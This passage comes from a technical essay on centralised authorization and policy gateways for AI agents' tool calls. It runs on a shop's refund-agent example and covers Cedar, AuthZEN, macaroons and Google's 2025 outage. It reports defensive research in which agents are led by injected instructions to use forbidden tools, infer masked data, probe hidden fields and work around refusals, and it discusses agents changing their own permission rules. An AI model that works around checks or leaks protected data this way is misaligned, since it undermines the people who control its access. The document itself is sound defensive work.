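These proofs are useful only if the software that evaluates the rules is also correct. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how AWS checked Cedar's. Its engineers wrote a short model of the software in Lean, a language with computer-checked proofs, and proved that a satisfied "forbid" rule always leads to a denial, that nothing is allowed without a "permit" rule, and that the order of the rules doesn't affect the result. The production software is a separate, much longer Rust program, so they also ran millions of random requests through both versions each day and compared the answers.

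Disselkoen and colleagues found 4 bugs in Cedar's validator, which checks rules for errors, through modelling and proofs, and 21 more in various components through random testing. They had no Lean model of the parser, which reads the text of the rules, so they could only test it. The proofs therefore don't cover all the software that makes a decision, but few companies check their own authorization code nearly as thoroughly.

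Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error during evaluation. If someone misspelled "limitCents" in rule 2, Cedar would ignore the prohibition, rule 1 would still permit the trainee's $40 refund, and the shop would pay it. The validator catches such mistakes by comparing the rules with the schema, so the shop should refuse to release any rule that fails validation.

### Rules that don't match what people meant

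No proof can establish that the shop wrote the rule it wanted. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example of a refund tool with a limit of "$500 or less", but its rule tests whether the amount is less than 500, so a refund of exactly $500 is refused. An analysis that looked for allowed refunds above $500 would miss this mistake, because the rule is too strict. The shop should therefore check that its rules allow the right requests as well as refuse the wrong ones.

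Some rules also have no precise version. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes converting a 56-point written policy for a clinical agent into Cedar. The resulting rules cover only the points that software can test from the agent's tool calls, such as whether a request is for more than 50 records, and leave out those that require judging what the agent writes. The shop could put "at most $100" in Cedar, but "be fair to customers who have waited a long time" would have to stay in the agent's instructions, where nothing enforces it.

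### A policy boundary around an agent's tools

In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (August 2026), Millstone, Akidau and colleagues tested a gateway that checks what a tool returns as well as what it receives. They call the design Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement because it enforces policy outside the model's reasoning. The researchers work at Redpanda Data, which uses a fuller version in production.

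Two sets of Cedar rules apply to each call. The owner of the data writes the first, which sets the most that any agent may do. Whoever builds an agent can write a second set for that agent, but it can only narrow the first. If S is the owner's policy and A the agent's, then everything the two allow together is within what the owner's policy allows alone:

T(S, A) ⊆ T(S)

The gateway holds the credential for the service behind it, so the agent can't call that service directly. For each call, the gateway can do the following:

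1. It permits the call, denies it or holds it for someone's approval.
2. It narrows a permitted call, for example by limiting a search to one team's records.
3. It sends the call to the service and receives the full response.
4. It removes records and fields that the agent may not see, and masks text that matches patterns such as passwords.
5. It gives the agent what is left.

At the shop, the gateway could do more than allow or deny a request. It could let the agent read a ticket but remove the customer's home address from it.

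The test had 71 tasks in copies of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work and support requests. Some tasks included an AI attacker that changed its approach after each reply. Four models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted the tasks, for a total of 3,621 trials across all conditions. The main comparison was between agents with six written rules about handling data and agents with the same rules plus the gateway, with about 850 trials for each group.

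| Outcome | Written rules only | Written rules and gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Any security failure | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Agent made a forbidden change | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Answer contained an exact protected value | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Agent completed the requested task | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Agent completed allowed work safely | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The written rules mostly affected what the agents told the user. Compared with having no written rules, they cut exact disclosures from 27.5% to 3.7%, but reduced the share of trials in which protected data reached the model only from 55.1% to 52.1%. A second model that reviewed the agents' answers could not stop protected data from reaching the agents either, because it acted only after the tools had run. In a test with one of the four models, 58.6% of trials with the reviewer had a security failure, compared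 with none of those with the gateway.

The raw percentages exaggerate the gateway's advantage because some scenarios had many more variants than others. When Millstone and colleagues gave each scenario equal weight, the reduction in security failures was still large, at 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9).

The fall in completed tasks is harder to interpret. Twelve of the 71 tasks asked for something the gateway was supposed to refuse or hold, and agents completed none of these with the gateway in place. Agents completed 90.0% of the tasks in which the gateway changed nothing, but there were only five such tasks. The experiment therefore can't show how often the gateway would interfere with ordinary work.

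### What the boundary missed

In four trials, an agent's answer contained a protected email address that the gateway had removed. The agent had worked out the address from the person's name and the company's usual format. In another trial, an agent searched a hidden email field for different words and reported how many records matched each one, which revealed part of what the field contained. A gateway that checks one call at a time can't easily prevent this kind of search, because each call is harmless by itself.

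The gateway also needs a description of the fields a tool returns before it can remove any. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source MCP servers, in which only 234 had a description of their output's structure. For the rest, somebody would have to write one and keep it up to date. The researchers wrote the descriptions for the simulated services used in the test.

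### Simpler gateways for tool calls

A gateway can also hide tools from an agent. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, tested an MCP proxy that gives each tool a category, such as payments or analytics, and shows an agent only the tools in categories its role allows. The proxy checks the category again when the agent makes a call, in case hidden text has named a tool the agent wasn't shown.

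Uppala gave three models 200 tasks designed to lead them to use a forbidden tool. In one, an analytics agent received a message, supposedly from the chief financial officer, demanding an urgent $5,000 refund. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the refund tool. With a written list of permitted tools, the models chose a forbidden one in 4.0% to 37.0% of tasks. The proxy hid the forbidden tools from the models, so the rate with it was necessarily zero. Its median processing time was about 1.5 milliseconds on a single machine.

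The rates for written lists are probably higher than they would be in everyday use, because the main test forced the models to choose a tool. In a separate test of 100 requests that the permitted tools could not satisfy, Claude Haiku 4.5 was allowed to choose no tool and did so 99% of the time, with or without the proxy. Uppala's categories are also too broad for the refund agent. The agent needs a payments tool, so the proxy would show it that tool and would not stop a $4,000 refund.

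Amazon's commercial gateway for agents' tools can enforce the amount. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced in March that companies could attach Cedar rules to the gateway. They can write the rules in plain English and have the software convert them to Cedar, but the $500 example shows why someone should check the result.

According to AWS's *policy schema constraints*, the only context a rule can use is the tool call's input. The gateway could therefore compare a refund with the $100 limit, but it could not look up the customer on ticket 5120. A trusted program would still have to supply the customer number.

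*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (October 2026) describes a design for agents on Kubernetes in which a gateway sends the decision point the identities of the agent and user, the tool's name and its arguments. The gateway also limits how often each agent may call each tool, which would help with the shop's daily cap. It records a fingerprint of each tool's description when someone approves it, so if an attacker later adds instructions to the description, the fingerprint no longer matches. The gateway can also remove suspicious markup from tools' responses as a precaution, but the design doesn't rely on this to stop prompt injection.

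### A standard way to ask for a decision

Decision points from different suppliers have traditionally used different request formats. Foojay's *An Introduction to OpenID AuthZEN and authzen-enforcer, a Java SDK* (2026) points out that a company that changed supplier had to rewrite every enforcement point. These differences discourage companies from centralising and make gaps more likely, because a decision point may have no library for the language a service is written in.

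AuthZEN, a working group of the OpenID Foundation, wrote *Authorization API 1.0* to solve this problem. The foundation's members approved it as a final specification in January 2026 (OpenID Foundation, *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved*, 2026). It covers the question an enforcement point sends, the answer the decision point returns, and how the enforcement point finds the decision point's address. It does not cover how people write or store the rules, so the shop could replace Cedar with another language by rewriting its rules, without changing its services.

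Two additions for agents became working group drafts in June. The first, COAZ, lets an MCP tool publish a description of the authorization check it needs, which a gateway can turn into a standard question. The second, AARP, covers requests that need something else first, such as a supervisor's approval. The OpenID Foundation (2026) gives the example of an agent trying to make a large payment to a supplier. The decision point denies the request but indicates that approval is possible, a manager approves the payment through the company's usual process, and the decision point evaluates the request again.

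This would give the shop's agent something useful to do when it can't issue Kim's $150 refund. Nick Davis, a vice-president at the identity company Okta, which supports the work, told the foundation that agents now work around a refusal "in increasingly complex ways". A clear route to approval may make such workarounds less common, but the bulk endpoint would still need its own check.

The OpenID Foundation's *Getting Cozy with COAZ* explains that COAZ and its MCP version still need two stages of approval. Companies can already build on the basic standard, but the parts designed for agents may change.

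### Whether centralising reduces flaws

Most of the evidence for central rules concerns whether they work, not how many flaws they prevent. Pang and colleagues report Zanzibar's speed and availability, but not whether Google's applications had fewer authorization flaws after moving to it. Barabanov and Makrushin compare the designs' benefits and drawbacks without measuring either. Millstone and colleagues compare agents with and without a single gateway and show that enforcement outside the model works better than written instructions, but they do not test the same services with separate rules and then with central ones.

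A central policy point should reduce some enforcement gaps, because two services can't disagree about the refund limit if both get the same answer from the same rule. But many of the flaws that Gorski and colleagues found in Android were in functions that left out a shared check, and centralizing the rule would not have fixed those. A company could measure the effect by running a tool such as NEO on its services before and after the change, and counting wrong rules and missing checks separately.

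## What can go wrong when authorization is centralised?

If all 20 of the shop's services get their refund decisions from one place, an outage there affects all of them. Suppose instead that each service has its own check, which is down 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. These outages will usually affect one service at a time. A single decision point with the same reliability would also be down about nine hours a year, but each outage would affect all 20 services at once.

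The shop could reply that a central service deserves more money and attention than 20 separate checks. Google's Zanzibar was available more than 99.999% of the time, which means at most about five minutes of downtime a year. Few companies can match that, and another of Google's central systems failed for much longer in 2025.

### Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025

Google Cloud checks that requests are authorized and within limits such as quotas, which cap how much a customer can use. The core program that does this, Service Control, runs separately in each region and reads policies from a database there, but Google copies changes to all of these databases almost instantly. Google's incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces in full, explains how this design failed.

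On 29 May, Google added quota checks to Service Control. Engineers released the code one region at a time, but the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, so the release never tested it. The code did not handle errors properly, and Google had not put it behind a feature flag, a switch that turns on a feature gradually. Google believes a flag would have exposed the problem before it reached customers.

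At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the databases and reached every region within seconds. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025) explains that Service Control crashed when it tried to use data that didn't exist. Each time it restarted, it read the same policy and crashed again.

Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. They had built an off switch for the new checks, and they had applied it everywhere within 40 minutes of the start of the outage. Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central-1, a larger region, many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database they shared. The copies lacked randomised exponential backoff, in which a program waits longer after each failed attempt and adds a random delay so that programs don't all retry at once. Full recovery in that region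 took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. The outage had also disabled Google's status page, so customers waited about an hour for the first official notice.

The faulty code checked quotas. SiliconANGLE's *Identity and access management failure in Google Cloud* (2025), published the same day, blamed a misconfiguration in access management, but Google's report describes no mistake in the permission rules. Requests also had to pass through Service Control, so a customer with the right permissions and plenty of quota left could still get an error. According to BTW Media's *One policy every region*, systems that were already running mostly kept working, but the interfaces for inspecting, changing and repairing them often failed.

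Regional copies are a standard defence against outages, but here every copy received the same bad data. The shop could have the same problem if it put a decision point beside each of its 20 services and sent every decision point a rule that crashed it.

Google promised to spread such data gradually, with time to detect problems, and to put changes to critical programs behind flags that are off by default. It also promised random backoff, status pages that keep working during cloud outages, and a Service Control made of isolated parts that "fail open".

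New rules take longer to apply when changes are spread gradually. The shop can let a lower refund limit reach its services over an hour, but it needs to cancel a stolen token immediately. It could send cancellations through a separate channel. A list of cancelled token numbers always has the same simple format, so it is less likely than a new rule to crash the software that reads it.

### Refusing or allowing when the check is down

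Failing open makes sense for a quota check, because if Google can't count requests for 40 minutes, some customers will just use more than their share. But if Google can't check who may read a database and allows everyone, strangers may copy the data. Google did not list which of Service Control's checks would fail open.

The shop should decide separately for each kind of operation whether to fail open or closed. Its refund agent handles 50,000 tasks a year, or about six an hour, so refusing all refunds for 40 minutes would delay about four customers. If the billing service failed open, nothing would enforce the $100 limit or the daily cap. An agent stuck in a loop that made five $100 refunds a second could pay out $1.2 million in the same 40 minutes. An attacker might also crash the decision point to remove the limits. Refunds should therefore fail closed, and the agent's program can queue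 them until the check works again.

Everyone may read the shop's opening hours, so refusing access to them during an outage would protect nothing and would stop the agent from answering customers. The file store can safely fail open for public files if it keeps its own record of which files are public, since it can't reach the decision point during an outage. However, a private file mislabelled as public would then be open to anyone whenever the decision point failed.

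Deletions should fail closed, and the file store shouldn't accept a cached approval for them, because staff may be unable to undo a mistaken deletion. But sometimes staff need to delete something urgently, such as a customer's passport photo that someone has published by mistake. The shop could keep an emergency account that works without the decision point and alerts a supervisor whenever anyone uses it. Its credentials must be stored where no agent can read them.

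If the shop used one setting for everything, every outage would either stop the agent from telling customers the opening hours or remove the limit on refunds.

A check can also fail open while the decision point is running normally. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) presents ScopeGate, a decision point for agents' tool calls that refuses a call if any error occurs. An early prototype refused a payment if the amount was greater than a ceiling. But checking whether NaN, a special value meaning "not a number", is greater than any number returns "false", so the prototype allowed a payment of NaN. A set of 48 hostile requests exposed the mistake. ScopeGate now requires a finite amount between zero and the ceiling, so it refuses values that nobody anticipated.

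### What an agent does after many refusals

An agent that keeps getting the same error may retry hundreds of times or look for another route, such as the bulk endpoint, whereas an employee would probably tell someone after five attempts. During an outage, constant retries can also overload a service that is restarting, as happened in us-central-1. The billing service should therefore return different errors for "the rules forbid this" and "the check is unavailable". When the check is unavailable, ordinary code in the agent's program should control the retries, with random backoff.

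Software can limit how many real refusals an agent receives before it is stopped. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a second model reviews the agent's riskier actions. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user how to proceed, or ends the process if there is no user to ask. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's tests, so stopping at the first refusal would interrupt many long tasks unnecessarily.

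Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, propose a system that reduces an agent's authority as refusals accumulate. Each agent has a trust score t, which starts at 0.8. A refusal or other anomaly multiplies the score by 0.7, and a normal action raises it slightly:

t′ = t + 0.01 × (1 − t)

Three refusals in a row reduce the score to 0.56, then 0.392, then 0.274. By default, the agent loses its write permissions after the second and all its permissions after the third.

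Lowering an agent's score after a refusal could block it for a long time over one unintended mistake. In AGENTCAP's sample banking policy, an agent needs a score of at least 0.8 to send money. A single refusal would reduce a score of 0.8 to 0.56, and the agent would need 79 normal actions to get back to 0.8. If the shop used these settings and counted failed checks as refusals, a short outage could leave the refund agent locked out long after the decision point had recovered.

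### One wrong rule in every service

A mistake in a central rule affects every service that uses it, but centralising doesn't necessarily increase the average number of services with a wrong rule. If 20 services each have their own refund rule, and each rule has a 2% chance of being wrong, the expected number of services with a wrong rule is 20 × 0.02 = 0.4. A single shared rule with a 2% chance of being wrong gives the same average, but any mistake affects all 20 services at once. However, the shop can review one rule far more carefully than 20. If this cuts the chance of a mistake to 0.2%, the average falls to 0.04, although a mistake would still affect all 20 services.

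Software can do some of the reviewing. Cedar's solver can test a rule against every possible request, and AGENTCAP's analyser looks for rules that interact badly. In a customer-service policy with eight permissions, the analyser found no allowed combination that would let an agent both read sensitive data and send it outside the company. It also found that no agent could ever delete a customer's record, because a rule on which permissions an agent must already have conflicted with a rule on which permissions it may not combine.

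The shop can also release a new rule in one service first and then in the others. An even safer first step is to evaluate the new rule alongside the old one for a few days, enforcing only the old one and logging every request on which they disagree.

Google's outage shows that a staged release tests only what happens during the stages. If the shop releases a rule about returned Christmas presents in November, the rule may pass through every stage unused and then fail in January. Staff should therefore test the rule in November with made-up requests like those they expect in January. Services also enforce different rules for a while during a staged release, which is the problem the shop centralised its rules to solve.

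### Who can edit the rules

Anyone who can edit the central rules can grant themselves any permission those rules control, in every service. An administrator's login to the policy system would therefore be more useful to an attacker than a login to the billing service alone.

Requiring a second person to approve each change makes a stolen login less useful, but it also slows down urgent changes. An administrator who discovers an attack at 3 a.m. may not be able to reach a colleague. The shop could let one person tighten the rules but require two to loosen them, using a solver, as Progent does, to determine whether a change tightens or loosens them. One person could still stop all refunds, by mistake or out of malice, but a colleague could reverse that in the morning. The shop might never recover money paid out under a loosened rule.

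Agents should not be able to edit the rules that limit them, either directly or through another program. The refund agent may have no access to the rules, but a coding agent that maintains the shop's software might be able to change the file that contains them or the program that releases them. In Claude Code's auto mode, a reviewer model has a default rule against letting an agent change its own permission settings. But when Anthropic tested the reviewer on 52 real cases of agents overstepping in various ways, it missed 17% of them. Removing the agent's write access to the rules is more dependable than relying on a reviewer.

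Mellafe Zuvic argues that no part of a policy should come from a model's output, even indirectly or when people prepare the policy in advance, and that the policy should not change during a conversation. This would keep a customer's text out of a list of approved bank accounts. It would also rule out Progent's model-written policies and any rule a developer drafted with an AI assistant, which is a major restriction when AI writes so much code. The shop could instead let agents propose rules and have two people approve them, but then it would depend on both people reading carefully.

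The decision point's own software and keys need protection too. Fly.io, a cloud hosting company, explains in *Operationalizing Macaroons* that it keeps the secret keys for its access tokens in a separate service on isolated machines. The service has only about 5,000 lines of code, and only a handful of Fly.io's many thousands of machines can create new tokens.

### Facts the decision point doesn't have

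The decision point has the rules, but most of the facts it needs are in other services. For example, the billing service may have the only record that customer 4711 already received $40 after a phone call. The billing service can include such facts in its request, the decision point can fetch them, or a trusted service can put them in a signed token. In each case, the decision may be wrong if a fact is false or out of date.

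The decision point can fetch false information from a service it trusts. For example, if the ticket service lets customers edit the account that should receive a refund, the decision point may get an attacker's account number. AGENTCAP deals with this by tracking where values come from. The policy labels fields as trusted or untrusted, and the software refuses a payment if the recipient appears only in untrusted text. In tests with GPT-4o as the agent, some attacks still succeeded because the attacker's value came from a field that nobody had labelled.

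Zanzibar's consistency tokens prevent some mistakes with old data, but they can't help when two requests arrive at the same moment. Suppose the shop has made 199 of its 200 permitted refunds for the day, and two programs each request permission to make another. The decision point reads a count of 199 both times and allows both refunds, so the shop makes 201. Each answer was correct when the decision point gave it. To prevent this, the billing service has to check the count and record the refund in a single step in its own database, which puts part of the rule back into the service's code.

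The decision point also can't determine why an agent is acting. The request for a $40 refund to customer 4711 is the same whether Kim wanted it or a hidden instruction caused it. AGENTCAP makes the agent choose a purpose from a fixed list, such as paying a bill. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao don't treat this choice as evidence of good intentions, because it comes from the model. The choice only prevents the agent from getting a token for one purpose and using it for another.

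The reviewer in Claude Code uses the user's messages and the agent's actions to try to infer what the user wanted. It does not read the agent's explanations, which might mislead it, or tool results, which might contain hidden instructions. In most of the failures that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

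### Authority that travels with the request

Some researchers would rather not check each request with a central service. They prefer capability systems, in which the request itself carries the authority, as Hardy recommended after the compiler overwrote Tymshare's billing records. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) is the fullest defence of this approach.

Miller and colleagues first argue that capabilities and access lists are more than two ways of storing the same information. In a grid of programs and resources, an access list is one resource's column and a program's capabilities are its row. The grid shows who has access at one moment, they argue, but leaves out how programs use that access and pass it on.

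With access lists, a program names a file and the system separately checks whether that program may use it. The name can come from anyone, including an attacker, and the program never has to specify which of its permissions it is using. Miller and colleagues call this "ambient authority". Capabilities avoid this, because an attacker who knows only a file's name can't get a program to open it.

Access lists also tend to name accounts, because administrators can't keep a list of every running program up to date. If two copies of the refund agent work on different tickets, both run as refund-agent and get the same permissions. In a capability system, each copy could hold only the right to refund the customer on its ticket.

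Capabilities suit agents that start, stop and delegate work all the time. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) argues that in open systems with short-lived agents, capabilities are easier to scale and delegate than access lists. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests a token that would let an agent use a file server only to read one project's folder.

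Miller and colleagues say an owner can withdraw access granted through a forwarder, a small program that passes requests on. This is their answer to the common objection that nobody can take a capability back. The shop gives the agent a capability for the forwarder instead of one for the receipts folder. To withdraw access, the shop stops the forwarder, which also cuts off any other agent that received the capability from the first one.

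Frantz (2015) quotes a complaint by Jerry Leichter, a fellow mailing-list member, that Miller and colleagues' paper *Capability Myths Demolished* "cheats a bit" by answering objections with extensions to the original idea. The complaint is less convincing for forwarders, because a researcher had already described them in 1974. But forwarders work best when the operating system or programming language controls how programs pass capabilities to each other. Miller and colleagues accept that the objection is correct if capabilities are like keys that anyone can copy and hand over.

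### How a macaroon works

Web tokens are copyable keys of this kind. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token whose holder can restrict what it permits without asking anyone. A macaroon contains a list of conditions, called caveats, and a code that protects them. The code comes from HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message. Nobody can produce the right code without the key, or work out the key from the code.

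Suppose the billing service has a secret key K:

1. It picks a random identifier n and computes s₀ = HMAC(K, n).
2. It adds a caveat and computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "amount ≤ $100"). It gives the agent's program n, the caveat and s₁, but not s₀.
3. The program adds a caveat for ticket 5120 and computes s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "payee = 4711"). It gives a sub-agent n, both caveats and s₂.
4. The sub-agent sends these with a refund request. The billing service uses K to compute the codes again, compares the last one with s₂ and checks that the request meets both conditions.

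The sub-agent can add more caveats, but it can't remove the one about the payee without s₁, which it never received. With OAuth, only the authorization server can narrow a token, as *AIP* (2026) points out. The agent's program must add the caveats before the model or its scripts can see the token. Otherwise, they could use the broader version.

A caveat can also require confirmation from another service. The billing service might issue a macaroon for a $150 refund that is valid only with a supervisor's approval. The agent takes the macaroon to an approval service, which returns a short-lived proof that the billing service can verify without contacting that service. Another caveat could require an audit service to record each refund first.

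In 2014 tests, computing an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, while a common type of public-key signature took 458. But checking a macaroon requires the secret key K, and anyone who has K can forge macaroons, so in practice only the service that issued a macaroon can check it. Birgisson and colleagues concede that macaroons have no real advantage over some older public-key designs except speed and ease of adoption.

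### Revocation, audit and confused deputies

| | Central rules | Macaroons | Capabilities controlled by the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| To withdraw access | Change the rule and wait for remembered decisions to expire | Wait for the token to expire, or check a list of cancelled tokens | Switch off the forwarder |
| To find out who has access | Read the rules | Look for every copy of every token | Trace which programs hold capabilities |
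| Protection against confused deputies | Depends on whether the request identifies the person and the task | Better, if the program uses the right token for each task | Best, because a program can't name a resource without having access to it |

Revoking access tends to require the central service that macaroons were supposed to avoid. *API Tokens*, another article from Fly.io, explains that a service that checks tokens without a central database loses the simplest way to revoke them. Fly.io's system therefore looks up each macaroon's identifier in a central database. Its servers cache the results and can use them to check any narrower macaroon made from the same one, so more than 98% of checks never reach the database.

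Fly.io cancels a macaroon by adding its identifier to a list, which also cancels every macaroon made from that one. Servers regularly fetch new cancellations. If a server loses contact with the central service for too long, it discards its cache and must check each token with the central service again. The servers could keep working through a short outage, but a long enough one would stop requests at Fly.io too.

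Central rules make audits easier. The shop can find out who may delete receipts by reading one set of rules, provided that every service follows them. The holder of a macaroon, however, can make a narrower copy without telling anyone. Fly.io keeps a permanent record of its token operations, but such a record can't include a copy until someone uses it.

Capabilities protect against confused deputy attacks better than central checks do. If ticket 5120 contains a hidden instruction to pay $90 to a second customer, an agent whose only macaroon names customer 4711 can't make the payment. A central rule can also refuse it, but only if the billing service sends the payee to the decision point and the decision point has the correct payee to compare it with.

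An agent with many capabilities can still be confused. Miller and colleagues warn about programs that try every key they have until one works. If the refund agent holds macaroons for 50 open tickets, including one from the second customer, it may use that customer's macaroon. Its program should therefore give it the authority for one ticket at a time. The narrowing also has to be automatic. *Operationalizing Macaroons* reports that Fly.io's customers rarely use their tokens' special features, and that most of the benefit has come from Fly.io's internal systems.

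Somebody must also decide what each new macaroon allows. If 20 services each issue macaroons with their own refund limits, those limits can differ, just as the separate checks did.

### Mixed designs

A company can keep its rules in one place and use them to issue tokens that carry their own limits, as AGENTCAP does. Its central policy engine evaluates each tool call and, if the rules allow it, issues a signed token for one action on one resource. In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once. A gateway checks that the token has a valid signature, hasn't been cancelled and has uses left, then passes the call to the tool. An agent can delegate its token to another agent in the same session, but the second agent can't use it for a different action or resource, or for longer.

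On AgentDojo, AGENTCAP reduced the attack success rate from 45.63% to 5.09% with GPT-4o and from 33.23% to zero with GPT-5.4. It also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed when there was no attack, by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also ran Progent with GPT-4o. Progent stopped about as many attacks as AGENTCAP, but agents completed 68.04% of ordinary tasks with Progent, compared with 78.35% with AGENTCAP. Progent's developers had found almost no loss of utility. Each figure for AGENTCAP comes from a single run, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao have not yet tested AGENTCAP against attackers who adapt to it.

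Longer-lived tokens let agents keep working while the decision point is down, but they also let agents keep working after their access has been withdrawn, unless services check for cancellations. Tokens that last 30 seconds would have been almost useless during Google's outage. Three-hour tokens would have lasted through even the slow recovery in us-central-1, but they could also let a dismissed employee's agent keep issuing refunds for up to three hours.

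The shop could give tokens different lifetimes. A token for reading the day's tickets could last a whole shift. When Kim opens ticket 5120, the decision point could issue a token for a $40 refund to customer 4711 that works once and expires after five minutes. The billing service would check this token itself and keep the daily count. Each deletion would need a new decision from the decision point. If the decision point then failed, the agent could keep reading tickets and Kim's refund would still go through, but new refunds and all deletions would have to wait.
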